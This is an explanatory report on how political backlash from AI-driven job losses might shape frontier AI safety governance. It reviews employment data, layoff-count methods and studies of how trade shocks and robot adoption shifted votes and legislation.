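# Political backlash from AI job losses and its effects on AI safety governance

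## The question, its terms and the state of the job market

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of programmers, illustrators and customer-service staff, and their makers expect them to do much more. People whose livelihoods are threatened by a technology have often organised against it or voted against politicians who favoured it. Backlash here means such opposition, whether to a technology, its makers or its political backers. AI safety governance means the rules and institutions meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. These include audits, licences, testing before release, limits on training and international agreements. Harm is catastrophic if it involves mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or something comparable that nobody could reverse. Workers who fear for their jobs may not be thinking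 about harm of this kind or the rules meant to prevent it.

The same companies, and often the same models, raise worries about both job losses and safety, so a government that acts on one will usually affect the other. It is hard to predict in which direction. Angry voters could give legislators the support they need to require audits or even a pause (a halt to frontier development until stated conditions are met). They could just as well reward a politician who blames immigrants, raises tariffs and promises to beat China to the most powerful systems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he argues that the longer serious policymaking waits, the more likely the eventual response is to be a hasty reaction to a crisis.

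Several steps lie between a lost job and a safer or more dangerous AI system. Someone loses work, or fears losing it, and blames software, the employer, foreigners or the government. Whom or what they blame shapes what they demand. Parties and unions take up some of these demands, and governments turn a few into policy. Those policies may then raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, or leave it unchanged. The process can stop at any step, or it can produce demands that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a programmer who lost her job to software but blames a visa holder (a case of misattribution) will ask for tighter borders rather than audits of frontier models.

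### Five outcomes

Careful regulation targets identified dangers and leaves the rest of the technology alone. An example is McGuire's proposal that the US government test advanced models for safety before deployment, as it does pharmaceuticals.

In this report, a "slowdown" is any policy that slows frontier AI development, by design or as a side effect. A pause would do so deliberately. A data-centre moratorium would work less directly, because it would temporarily ban building new facilities to house AI computers but allow training to continue in existing ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium until strong regulations are in place.

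Scapegoating directs the anger at people who did not cause the job losses. An example would be a cut in skilled-worker visas presented as the answer to jobs lost to software. Such a cut would already have supporters. In December 2024, part of Donald Trump's coalition attacked the H-1B visa programme, which US firms use to hire foreign specialists, in the name of protecting American workers.

In national racing, a government treats speed as a matter of national security and waives safety requirements for its own laboratories on the grounds that a rival will not wait. A government that wants to stay ahead is racing only if it treats its lead as the reason not to regulate. McGuire, for example, wants the US to keep the largest possible lead over China by denying China American chips and models, but he argues that such a lead would leave room to regulate at home.

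Erratic policy swings between extremes or contradicts itself. A legislature might ignore AI for years, ban it from whole occupations after one bad month of layoffs, and repeal the ban after the next election. The United States has some of the conditions for erratic policy. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, by McGuire's count, while the White House framework of March 2026 focused on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Several of these outcomes could occur together. For example, a government could license frontier models and cut visas in the same year.

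### Labour policy, rules on use and rules on development

People in this debate use the word "regulation" for policies with very different targets, which causes much confusion. Labour policy is aimed at workers. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, pointed out that US unemployment insurance excludes many people, such as app-based workers, and pays little to those who qualify, and that retraining programmes have a poor record. He proposed an emergency fund for displaced workers, financed in part by taxes on AI laboratories or on the corporations that adopt their products fastest. Such a fund would compensate workers for their losses but, apart from the tax, leave the technology as it is.

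Rules on using AI at work apply to employers. They might require a firm to give notice before it automates a department, require a human to make any decision to dismiss someone, or forbid the use of AI for certain tasks. Laboratories have to follow rules on developing frontier AI, whether or not any employer buys their products. One such rule might require them to test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon.

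A union can therefore win everything it asks for in the workplace without making any frontier model safer. A contract that keeps AI-written scripts out of a film studio does not affect what a laboratory trains next. Conversely, Frazier argues that a "kill switch" for a dangerous system will do little for workers who are losing their livelihoods. He does see some overlap. The experts who track AI's effects on employment might also help to detect other risks, and a stronger relief programme would help after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Such a programme would not prevent the attack, however. A more promising link is financial, because restrictions on use reduce the revenue that laboratories use to pay for their next models. The strength of this link depends on how much revenue the restricted uses bring in.

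### How much displacement there is

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance to be hired, because a machine or program now does the work. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or assist, and an exposed job may well survive or even improve. Public debate often confuses the two. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) puts the number of jobs exposed to automation by AI at 300 million worldwide. That figure is about tasks and is not a forecast of 300 million dismissals.

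The most closely watched evidence on displacement comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month through June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI and compared how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It found no sign of widespread job loss overall. Employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

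Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. The study's headline figure combines these changes. Exposed occupations employ 19% fewer young workers than they would if their numbers had grown as they did in the less exposed occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs; the shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. The shortfall is largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks more than to assist with them. Older workers show no comparable gap.

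Whether AI caused the employment gap for young workers is in dispute, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that it did. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the divergence predates the wide use of generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the cause. An analysis by the New York Fed also points to remote work. It found that firms were less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done from home, and it found no role for AI in the rise of unemployment among younger workers.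 The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed to AI.

These objections are strong against the claim that AI explains the weak job market for young people as a whole, but weaker against the narrower finding. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors control for remote work, and it has continued to widen through mid-2026. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the gap is largest where AI replaces tasks. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody can yet say how much.

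The national figures for November 2026 are hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and revisions lowered the total for the previous two months by 78,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, attributes that decline to a smaller workforce. Because retirements are rising and immigration is falling, the economy now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. There were 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in the week of Thanksgiving, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment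 are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

Reuters also describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market. This is consistent with the low number of claims, because claims count people who lose a job and leave out graduates who were never hired. If AI affects employment mainly through hiring, as the payroll data suggest, its effects could grow for some time without showing up in the layoff statistics.

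### Where the counts of "jobs lost to AI" come from

News reports and politicians nevertheless cite exact totals. Most of these come from one company, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed employees find new work and publishes a monthly tally of job cuts. It attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, about 21% of all cuts in that period, according to the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The company has attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when it began tracking AI as a reason.

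This tally counts job cuts that employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. HR Dive, a trade publication, says the data come from public statements, government filings and similar sources. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, notes in its guide to the report that a cut may involve a vacant or merely planned post, and that some cuts may never happen. The tally also includes long-range plans. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) names Procter & Gamble, which intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, under consumer products, the sector with the most cuts in November. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) cautions that the stated reasons don't independently measure what drove each cut.

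The series should be treated with caution. The AI figure was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, and job losses from machines taking over work would not plausibly swing that much. In the first half of 2025 Challenger attributed 75 cuts to AI and 20,000 to technology more broadly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributed 54,836 to AI for the whole year. Employers' willingness to cite AI must have changed at least as much as their software's capabilities. The figures can also understate AI cuts, since Andy Challenger suspected in 2025 that firms were hiding them under the label "technological update". The count also leaves out people whom firms never hired.

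Announced job cuts of all kinds came to 692,510 by November 2026, down 41% from the year before, though much of that drop reflects the end of the mass cuts to the federal workforce in 2025. Excluding government, CME Group finds that cuts ran at a similar pace in the first four months of 2025 and 2026.

News stories and political reports sometimes describe announced job cuts as jobs already lost. ПРАЙМ's *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's story on the Challenger figures, has a headline that translates as "Americans have lost more than 200,000 jobs because of the adoption of AI". A report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, listed 54,694 "jobs lost in 2025", the same number as Challenger's count of announced cuts up to November of that year.

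Another much-repeated claim, that AI caused nearly half of the technology layoffs of early 2026, comes from RationalFX, a finance website. In March the site tied 9,238 of 45,363 technology layoffs worldwide, about 20%, to AI, as Sherman (2026) reported in *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026*. A few weeks later the share had jumped to 37,638 of 78,557, or 48%, because RationalFX had classed all 25,254 cuts at the software company Oracle as AI-driven, according to ITEdgeNews (2026), which carried the analysis. Without Oracle, the share is 23%, slightly more than in March. RationalFX included Oracle because the company was moving resources into automation and AI infrastructure, but a firm can cut staff to pay for data centres without AI doing any of their work. TweakTown, a technology site that got the figure via the newspaper Nikkei Asia, described all 37,638 layoffs as "directly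 linked" to AI implementation and workflow automation.

A third kind of figure comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists estimated in April 2026 that AI had lowered monthly US payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs over the past year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, as reported in BeInCrypto's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month*. The estimate comes from a model that compares the actual economy with an imagined one without AI, so the 16,000 jobs can't be matched to particular people. It implies a small effect. It is still a better guide to the size of that effect than the announcements, because it at least tries to isolate a cause and allows for jobs that AI helps to create.

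### Why fear can move politics before losses do

Even small measured job losses can provoke a strong political reaction. Voters judge the national economy as well as their own position, which political scientists call sociotropic voting, so someone with a secure job can still vote on what she believes is happening to other people's jobs. An OECD survey described in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* suggests that worry about AI job losses is more widespread than the losses themselves. Of the workers surveyed, 16% were extremely or very worried about losing their job to AI within a year, and another 40% were at least somewhat concerned. Among employers that had adopted AI, 11% had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and only a fraction of those named AI as a major reason.

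Much of what people believe about jobs nationally comes from company heads. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that "there is going to be real pain" and that "whole categories of jobs" will disappear; Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase has said that AI "will eliminate jobs". McGuire cites both as signs of what is coming, but neither forecast includes a date or number by which anyone could check it, and both men have a stake in how investors see AI. Layoff announcements have a similar weakness. When the payments company Block cut its staff from roughly 10,000 to about 6,000, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, denied any financial difficulty and credited the growing capability of AI tools, as TechNode Global (2026) reported. He may have been right, but Peter Cappelli, a management scholar, told Fortune (2026) that many such announcements, read closely, express only a hope that AI will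 cover the work, and that firms make them because "that's what they think investors want to hear". Voters read these announcements too, and a message meant to raise a share price can frighten them.

Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, anticipated much of this in early 2025. His *AI Policy & Labor Politics* argued that jobs could come to dominate AI policy and crowd out both safety and geopolitics. He reasoned that people notice job losses in their own lives, among friends and in the news, and that they would notice losses from AI more than most because AI affects many regions and sectors. Job security also strongly influences how people vote, and parties have long campaigned on jobs and have policies ready, from negotiated job guarantees to bans on automating certain tasks. A government could also simply stop granting quick permits and supporting new power plants, and might do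 so before any losses appeared at scale.

Leicht saw three options for people who campaign on AI safety, each with a drawback. They could ally with threatened workers, but politicians friendly to technology would stop listening to them. They could side with the technologists, but they would share in the backlash when it came. Or they could stay out of party politics, but nobody would spend political capital on their proposals. He also expected trouble on the American right, where voters who had backed Trump for jobs shared a coalition with technology executives who regard any slowdown as unconscionable. His test case was the H-1B dispute, in which the executives more or less prevailed.

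Leicht's argument has held up fairly well, but it has weaknesses. He assumed near-term displacement and did not try to show it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time that programmers were already seeing their work automated without much protest. Leicht replied that the tools were not yet good enough to displace anyone, but that the next generation would be. The tools have since improved a great deal, and the payroll data suggest that they mainly affect people who do not get hired. This is a problem for his claim about visibility, because graduates whose applications go unanswered can only guess at the cause, while dismissed workers know they have lost something and often hear why. The breadth of the losses may also weaken a movement where Leicht expects it to help, because losses spread thinly over every region leave no single town with a closed factory to organise around.

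Mowshowitz's larger objection was that the arrival of AI more capable than humans would matter far more than all of this. Leicht answered that politics will decide which safety measures are feasible and how fast AI develops, and therefore what kind of future follows. He seems right about that, which is why it is worth tracing how job losses affect safety rules. His prediction that jobs would displace every other AI issue has been less accurate, since safety incidents and local objections to data centres have also driven the politics of 2026. When McGuire wrote, AI was still missing from Gallup's list of the issues most important to American voters. In a poll or an election result, anger over data centres or a rogue system can look like anger over jobs, but it may lead to quite different laws.

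## What import competition did to votes and to legislation

AI has not yet displaced enough workers to show how voters respond, so the evidence has to come from earlier job losses. The case economists have studied most closely is the China shock, the surge of manufactured imports from China around the turn of the century. It is the standard example of a trade shock, a sudden rise in import competition that hits some regions much harder than others. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and US imports rose most steeply just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, according to *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020). American towns that made the same goods lost jobs, and their unemployment rose while house prices and tax revenues fell. Other towns were barely affected, so researchers can test whether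 the places that lost more also voted differently afterwards.

### Measuring a region's exposure

Factories close for many reasons, so a simple comparison of regions by jobs lost would not isolate the effect of trade. Researchers instead calculate how much import competition each region should have faced, given the industries it had before the shock. They multiply the share of the region's workers in each industry by the national rise in imports per worker in that industry, and add up the results:

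Exposure of region r = sum over all industries k of (L_rk / L_r) × (ΔM_k / L_k)

Here L_rk is the number of workers in industry k in region r, L_r is the region's total workforce, ΔM_k is the national rise in imports from China in industry k, and L_k is the number of workers in that industry nationwide. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines national shifts in imports with local shares of employment.

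Suppose a country has 100,000 furniture workers and 200,000 machinery workers. Furniture imports rise by $2 billion, or $20,000 per furniture worker, and machinery imports rise by $400 million, or $2,000 per machinery worker. Two invented counties, Ashby and Brook, each employ a quarter of their workers in manufacturing, but Ashby's factories mostly make furniture and Brook's mostly make machinery.

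| Industry | Rise in imports per worker | Ashby's share of workers | Ashby's exposure | Brook's share of workers | Brook's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | $20,000 | 20% | $4,000 | 5% | $1,000 |
| Machinery | $2,000 | 5% | $100 | 20% | $400 |
| Services | $0 | 75% | $0 | 75% | $0 |
| Total | | 100% | $4,100 | 100% | $1,400 |

Ashby's exposure is nearly three times Brook's. If the Republican vote then rose by three points in Ashby and one point in Brook, the $2,700 gap in exposure would go with a two-point gap in the vote, or about 0.7 points per $1,000. Studies estimate this slope from thousands of places and adjust for other differences between them. Autor and colleagues hold the share of manufacturing constant, as in this example, so that they do not simply compare factory towns with university towns. They also measure the rise in imports relative to the size of the US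 market for each product instead of per worker, but the logic is the same.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more. In a housing boom, furniture imports and furniture jobs may grow together, which would hide the harm done by Chinese competition. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity that is related to US imports but should have no separate connection with US politics. Autor and colleagues use the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture is selling fast in Japan and Denmark as well as in Ohio, the likely cause is a more productive Chinese industry. They predict each American region's exposure from these foreign figures and the region's industries ten years earlier, then relate votes to the predicted exposure alone.

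Critics have found several weaknesses in such designs. If demand rose in all the rich countries together, the instrument would bring back the problem it was supposed to remove. The local shares can also mislead, because counties that made furniture in 1990 may have differed from other counties in religion, schooling or race, and may have been moving to the right anyway. *Bartik Instruments* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, 2020) showed that many studies of this kind rely on the shares being unrelated to any such trend. *Shift-Share Designs* (Adão, Kolesár and Morales, 2019) showed that the usual calculations can make the estimates look more precise than they are, because distant counties with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together. This matters for the political results, several of which are only just statistically significant at conventional levels. The method also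 measures only differences between regions, so it would miss a shock that moved every county by the same amount.

### How exposed regions voted

Autor and colleagues find that between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by about 12 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The Republican share of the vote hardly changed, however. Republicans seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in safe ones. The Republican gains in House seats first appeared in the 2010 election, when most of the import surge was over.

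Exposure also weakened the political centre. From 2002 to 2010, campaign donations from the most liberal third of donors grew by about 35% more in the harder-hit district, and those from the most conservative third by about 23% more, while donations from moderates did not clearly change. By 2016, the probability of electing a conservative Republican had risen by 13 percentage points more in the harder-hit district, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Conservative Republicans gained in exposed counties with a non-Hispanic White majority, while liberal Democrats replaced moderate ones in other exposed counties. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives.

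The effect on presidential elections was small but may have been decisive. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by about one point more in harder-hit counties than in less exposed ones. Autor and colleagues calculate that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have carried Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016 and won the presidency. They acknowledge that the calculation is restrictive because it assumes trade affected the election only through these local vote shares, so it is best read as showing how close the election was.

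Che, Lu and colleagues had found the opposite effect in *Does Trade Liberalization with China Influence U.S. Elections?* (2016). They studied the US decision in 2000 to grant China permanent normal trade relations, which removed the threat of sudden tariff increases. In elections up to 2010, the counties most exposed to this change moved towards the Democrats. They attributed this to Democrats in Congress being more likely than Republicans at the time to support limits on imports and help for workers. Autor and colleagues also find no Republican gain in House vote shares over those years. The two studies disagree about presidential elections, but they cover different years and measure exposure differently.

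The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the US and Mexico from January 1994, produced a much clearer shift. In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024) compared counties by how much their industries had relied on tariffs for protection from Mexican goods. In a 2022 draft of the paper, they estimated that by 2000 employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen by roughly 5% to 8% relative to the least exposed quarter. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths from the mid-1980s until 1993, which makes it more likely that NAFTA was the cause. The population of the exposed counties did not fall, so people who lost their jobs mostly stayed and voted there.

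These counties, many of them in the upper South, had been the most Democratic of the four groups before NAFTA. By the early 2000s they voted at least as Republican as any other. Surveys that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1994 show that many who favoured protection moved towards the Republicans in that time, before most of the job losses could have occurred. They seem to have been reacting to the agreement and to Bill Clinton, the Democratic president who signed it. The Democrats had been the more protectionist party in the 1970s and 1980s.

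Choi and colleagues suspect that NAFTA moved voters in one direction, while the China shock did not, because NAFTA received more public attention. Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, won 19% of the presidential vote in 1992 in a campaign that emphasized his opposition to NAFTA, and the evening news covered the agreement far more than it later covered the easing of trade with China. Voters knew which party had let them down, and the other party could win their votes even though it also had many supporters of free trade.

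In Europe, import competition mainly benefited the radical right, meaning parties that are nationalist, anti-immigration and hostile to established elites. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied elections in 15 Western European countries from 1988 to 2007, using Chinese exports to the United States as their instrument. Regions with greater exposure moved to the right, especially towards nationalist and radical-right parties. Many of these parties, they note, combined free-market policies at home with protection against foreign goods. Voters who had lost out from trade were therefore not necessarily voting for a larger welfare state.

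Colantone and Stanig applied the same method to the British referendum of June 2016, in which 51.9% voted to leave the European Union. Their paper *Global Competition and Brexit* (2016) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to Chinese imports was associated with about two more percentage points for Leave. Exposure ranged from about 60 euros per worker in central London to 750 in Leicester, according to a summary published by the LSE. Leicester narrowly voted to remain, so the relationship holds only on average. The estimate also compares regions with each other, so it cannot show whether Leave would have lost nationally without Chinese import competition.

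Service workers, whose jobs Chinese goods did not threaten directly, responded to their region's exposure about as strongly as manufacturing workers did. This is the sociotropic voting described earlier, applied to a region instead of a nation. It suggests that many more people can change their vote than lose their jobs.

### From votes to laws

Members of Congress responded to the China shock well before it changed who held their seats. *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) found that House members from harder-hit districts became more likely to support protectionist trade bills. Autor and colleagues report that the effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. These members did not change how they voted on other subjects, and the shock did not make them more likely to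 lose their seats or face a primary challenge, at least up to the 2008 election. They may have protected themselves by giving their districts what they wanted on trade. If so, election results alone would understate the political effect of job losses.

The response spread from trade to foreign policy. Two other studies that Autor and colleagues cite, by Kleinberg and Fordham (2013) and by Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang (2015), found that legislators from districts hit harder by import competition were more likely to support measures rebuking China.

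These votes took a long time to produce much law. The House passed a bill against Chinese currency policy in 2010 and the Senate passed another in 2011, but neither was enacted. Large tariffs on Chinese goods came only in 2018, when President Trump imposed them under a 1974 statute without needing a new law from Congress. By then most of the factory jobs had been gone for a decade, and the tariffs could do little for the people who had lost them.

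Governments could also have compensated displaced workers for their losses. The United States has had a programme to do this since 1962, called Trade Adjustment Assistance. It offers retraining and income support to workers once the Department of Labor certifies that they lost their jobs because of imports. Researchers can use the programme to test an old political bargain, in which those who lose from open trade accept it in return for help.

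*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) found that voters punished a sitting president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost to other causes. Between 2000 and 2004, they did so less in places where the government had certified more of the affected workers for assistance. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc 2021) associates assistance with weaker demand for protection from imports, and *Trump and Trade* (Ritchie and You 2021) associates it with less support for Trump in 2016. The size of the effect is uncertain because places that obtain certification may differ from those that don't, for example by having stronger unions to file the petitions.

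The programme was too small to show whether compensation can prevent a backlash. Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2020), in an early draft of the NAFTA study, noted that approvals for assistance rose in exposed counties but covered a tiny share of the jobs lost. Disability insurance and food aid also grew, but by little compared with the fall in employment. The programme's authority to certify new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. The evidence suggests only that compensation can soften a backlash among the people it reaches. Nobody has tested whether a programme large enough to reach most displaced workers would have prevented the backlash.

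### Economic and cultural explanations

Many political scientists doubt that trade, or economic loss of any kind, is the main reason for the rise of the radical right. Norris and Inglehart (2019), in *Cultural Backlash*, attribute it to a long-term change in values. Since the 1970s, younger and better-educated people have become more liberal about religion, sexuality, race and national identity. Older and more conservative people, who had assumed that most of the country agreed with them, came to feel like strangers in it and turned to parties that promised to restore the old order. In their surveys, cultural attitudes predict support for such parties better than income or employment does. Norris and Inglehart accept that economic hardship can deepen the resentment but do not think it is the source.

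Margalit (2019) makes a different objection in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*. He accepts that economic shocks move some votes, perhaps enough to change the result of a close election, but points out that they may still explain only a small part of a party's total support. In the 2016 American election, for example, a difference of one percentage point between more and less exposed counties could have decided the result, but import competition cannot account for most of the roughly 46% of the national vote that Trump won. Margalit also suggests that economic complaints can express discontent that is cultural in origin.

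Economists who study trade reply that cultural attitudes may themselves result from economic shocks. The best evidence comes from the referendum study, in which Colantone and Stanig found that import competition worsened attitudes to immigration, while the number of immigrants in a region had no clear relationship with those attitudes. They also found that concern about immigration strongly predicted a vote for Leave, and that exposure to Chinese imports predicted little more once they controlled for that concern. The second result would favour the cultural explanation if taken alone. But if imports made people resent immigrants and that resentment led them to vote Leave, controlling for it removes part of the effect of the imports. Colantone and Stanig suggest that people may have blamed immigration for an economic decline that had other causes.

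Colantone and Stanig (2018) qualified part of this argument in the journal version of their article. They still found no association between immigration as a whole and votes for Leave, but they did find one for immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU, so local experience of immigration was relevant. A separate paper, *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018), extended the approach to attitudes in 15 Western European countries by matching survey respondents' answers to the import shock in their region.

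A model by Gennaioli and Tabellini, which Autor and colleagues describe, offers one possible reason why a factory closure might lead to a dispute about nationality instead of wages. In the model, people can identify mainly with their class or with a cultural group. When globalisation makes the cultural division more prominent, the people it harms become more protectionist but ask for less redistribution, because they no longer see politics as a contest between rich and poor. Politicians can encourage this change for their own benefit. The model fits the European pattern, in which voters in declining regions supported parties that offered protection from foreigners and free markets at home.

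The economic and cultural explanations seem to address different questions. Economic shocks help to explain why votes changed in particular places at particular times, which a slow change in values across whole countries cannot easily explain. Culture helps to explain how people interpreted the shock. In the NAFTA study, protectionist voters with conservative social views moved to the Republicans more than protectionists with liberal ones, and White voters moved more than others. *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (Colantone and Stanig, 2019) likewise describes the two accounts as partly complementary, and puts much of the blame on governments that failed to deal with the unequal effects of economic shocks. The size of the job losses will therefore not be enough to predict a backlash against AI, because existing cultural divisions, and the politicians ready to use them,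 will influence whom people turn against.

### How AI may differ from imports

The China shock was concentrated in a limited number of places, which Autor and colleagues think partly explains its political force. They contrast it with technological change, which has affected wealthy cities full of professionals as well as factory towns. If AI affects as many regions as Leicht expects, a shift-share study would find little difference between them, and might detect no political effect even if opinion had shifted across the whole country. Concentrated losses also have more political effect in district-based electoral systems, where a few thousand angry voters in the right district can unseat a legislator. With AI, towns that depend on call centres may come closest to the China shock's pattern of concentrated losses.

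Voters could also blame import competition on foreigners, and governments could respond with tariffs. American workers who lose their jobs to AI will usually lose them to software their employer buys from an American company. A tariff on Chinese goods would not help them, although politicians might still propose one. In Europe, where many employers buy their AI from American firms, nationalism could more easily lead to restrictions on the technology itself. Hostility to foreigners might then slow the use of AI in one place while encouraging a race to develop it in another.

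The China shock was also slow. Nine years passed between China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Republican gains of 2010, and another eight before the tariffs. The United States had enough time to build a serious system of compensation but did not. Employers can adopt software faster than China could build factories, so a large wave of displacement might leave parties only a year or two to respond, with whatever proposals they had ready. Voters may move even sooner. Some changed party while NAFTA was still being debated, when they had a specific law to oppose and a president to blame. There has been no equivalent decision on AI yet, so the comparison of federal preemption with NAFTA that surfaced in the 2026 campaign could prove important.

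## What robots and computers did to votes

Machines were replacing factory and office workers long before generative AI, and researchers have studied whether this changed how those workers voted. Their findings may be a better guide to AI's political effects than the trade studies, because these workers were competing with machines rather than foreign factories. Most researchers find that workers exposed to automation moved to the right, but they disagree about why.

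### Measuring exposure to automation

An area's exposure to robots depends on how many its industries have installed, unlike exposure to AI, which is based on workers' tasks. Researchers calculate it with the shift-share method of the trade studies, replacing the rise in imports with the national rise in robots per thousand workers in each industry. If a fifth of an area's workers make cars, and carmakers nationwide add ten robots per thousand workers, the car industry adds 2 to the area's exposure. The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, which includes reprogrammable machines that work without an operator and can do several tasks, such as welding and packing, but excludes software.

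Studies of computers usually score each occupation by how routine its tasks are, meaning how far the work follows fixed procedures that a programmer could write down. Bookkeepers and machine operators score high, while care workers score low. A person's exposure is her occupation's score, and a region's exposure is the share of its workers in routine jobs.

Regional figures hide differences between neighbours, since a robot may cost a welder his job and raise the pay of the engineer who maintains it. For this reason Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured exposure person by person. They could not simply use each person's current job, because automation might already have pushed a former welder into a warehouse. They instead estimated which jobs someone of that age, sex and education would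 probably have held in the region before robots spread:

Exposure of a person = [sum over all occupations of (probability of holding the occupation × how easily machines can do it)] × pace of robot adoption in the country at the time

Suppose a man has a 60% chance of having been a machine operator (automatability 0.8) and a 40% chance of having been a salesman (automatability 0.3). His vulnerability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. A woman with a 10% chance of having been a machine operator and a 90% chance of having been in sales has a vulnerability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. If robot adoption doubles, both exposures double, and so does the gap between them.

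### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied the regional measure to the United States. Across 3,108 counties, they related the rise in robots between 2011 and 2015 to the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. Before any adjustment, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain of about 2.0 percentage points. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than one at the 25th, which implies an additional gain of 1.3 points. When they controlled for demographics, industry, Chinese imports and routine jobs, and compared only counties in the same state, the 2.0-point estimate fell to 0.5.

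Some local event might have both encouraged firms to buy robots and changed votes. To deal with this, Frey and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1980. This gave their preferred estimate, 1.3 points per robot. They then estimated how each state would have voted if robot exposure had risen less. In every county, they multiplied 1.3 by the hypothetical reduction in robots and moved that many points of the vote from Trump to Clinton.

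| | Actual result | Rise in exposure 10% smaller | 75% smaller | 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's margin in Michigan (% of votes) | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Trump's margin in Wisconsin (% of votes) | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Trump's margin in Pennsylvania (% of votes) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

With almost no increase in robots, Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency, though Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. This result depends heavily on the estimate used. With 0.5 points per robot instead of 1.3, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won the presidency.

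The evidence for the larger number is not especially strong, so the study better supports the claim that robots helped Trump than the claim that they won him the election. The prediction from 1980 industries still uses American robot purchases, so it cannot rule out that something else happening in the industries that bought robots explains the result. Frey and colleagues also tried using robot adoption in ten European countries as an instrument, which would help with that problem. But with all the controls included, European adoption barely predicted American exposure, and the resulting estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

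Autor and colleagues say Clinton would have won the same three states if the China shock had been smaller. Both calculations could be right, because the election was so close that several causes could each have changed the winner. Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which machines had taken over, and the promise could appeal to voters whether or not they knew why the jobs had gone.

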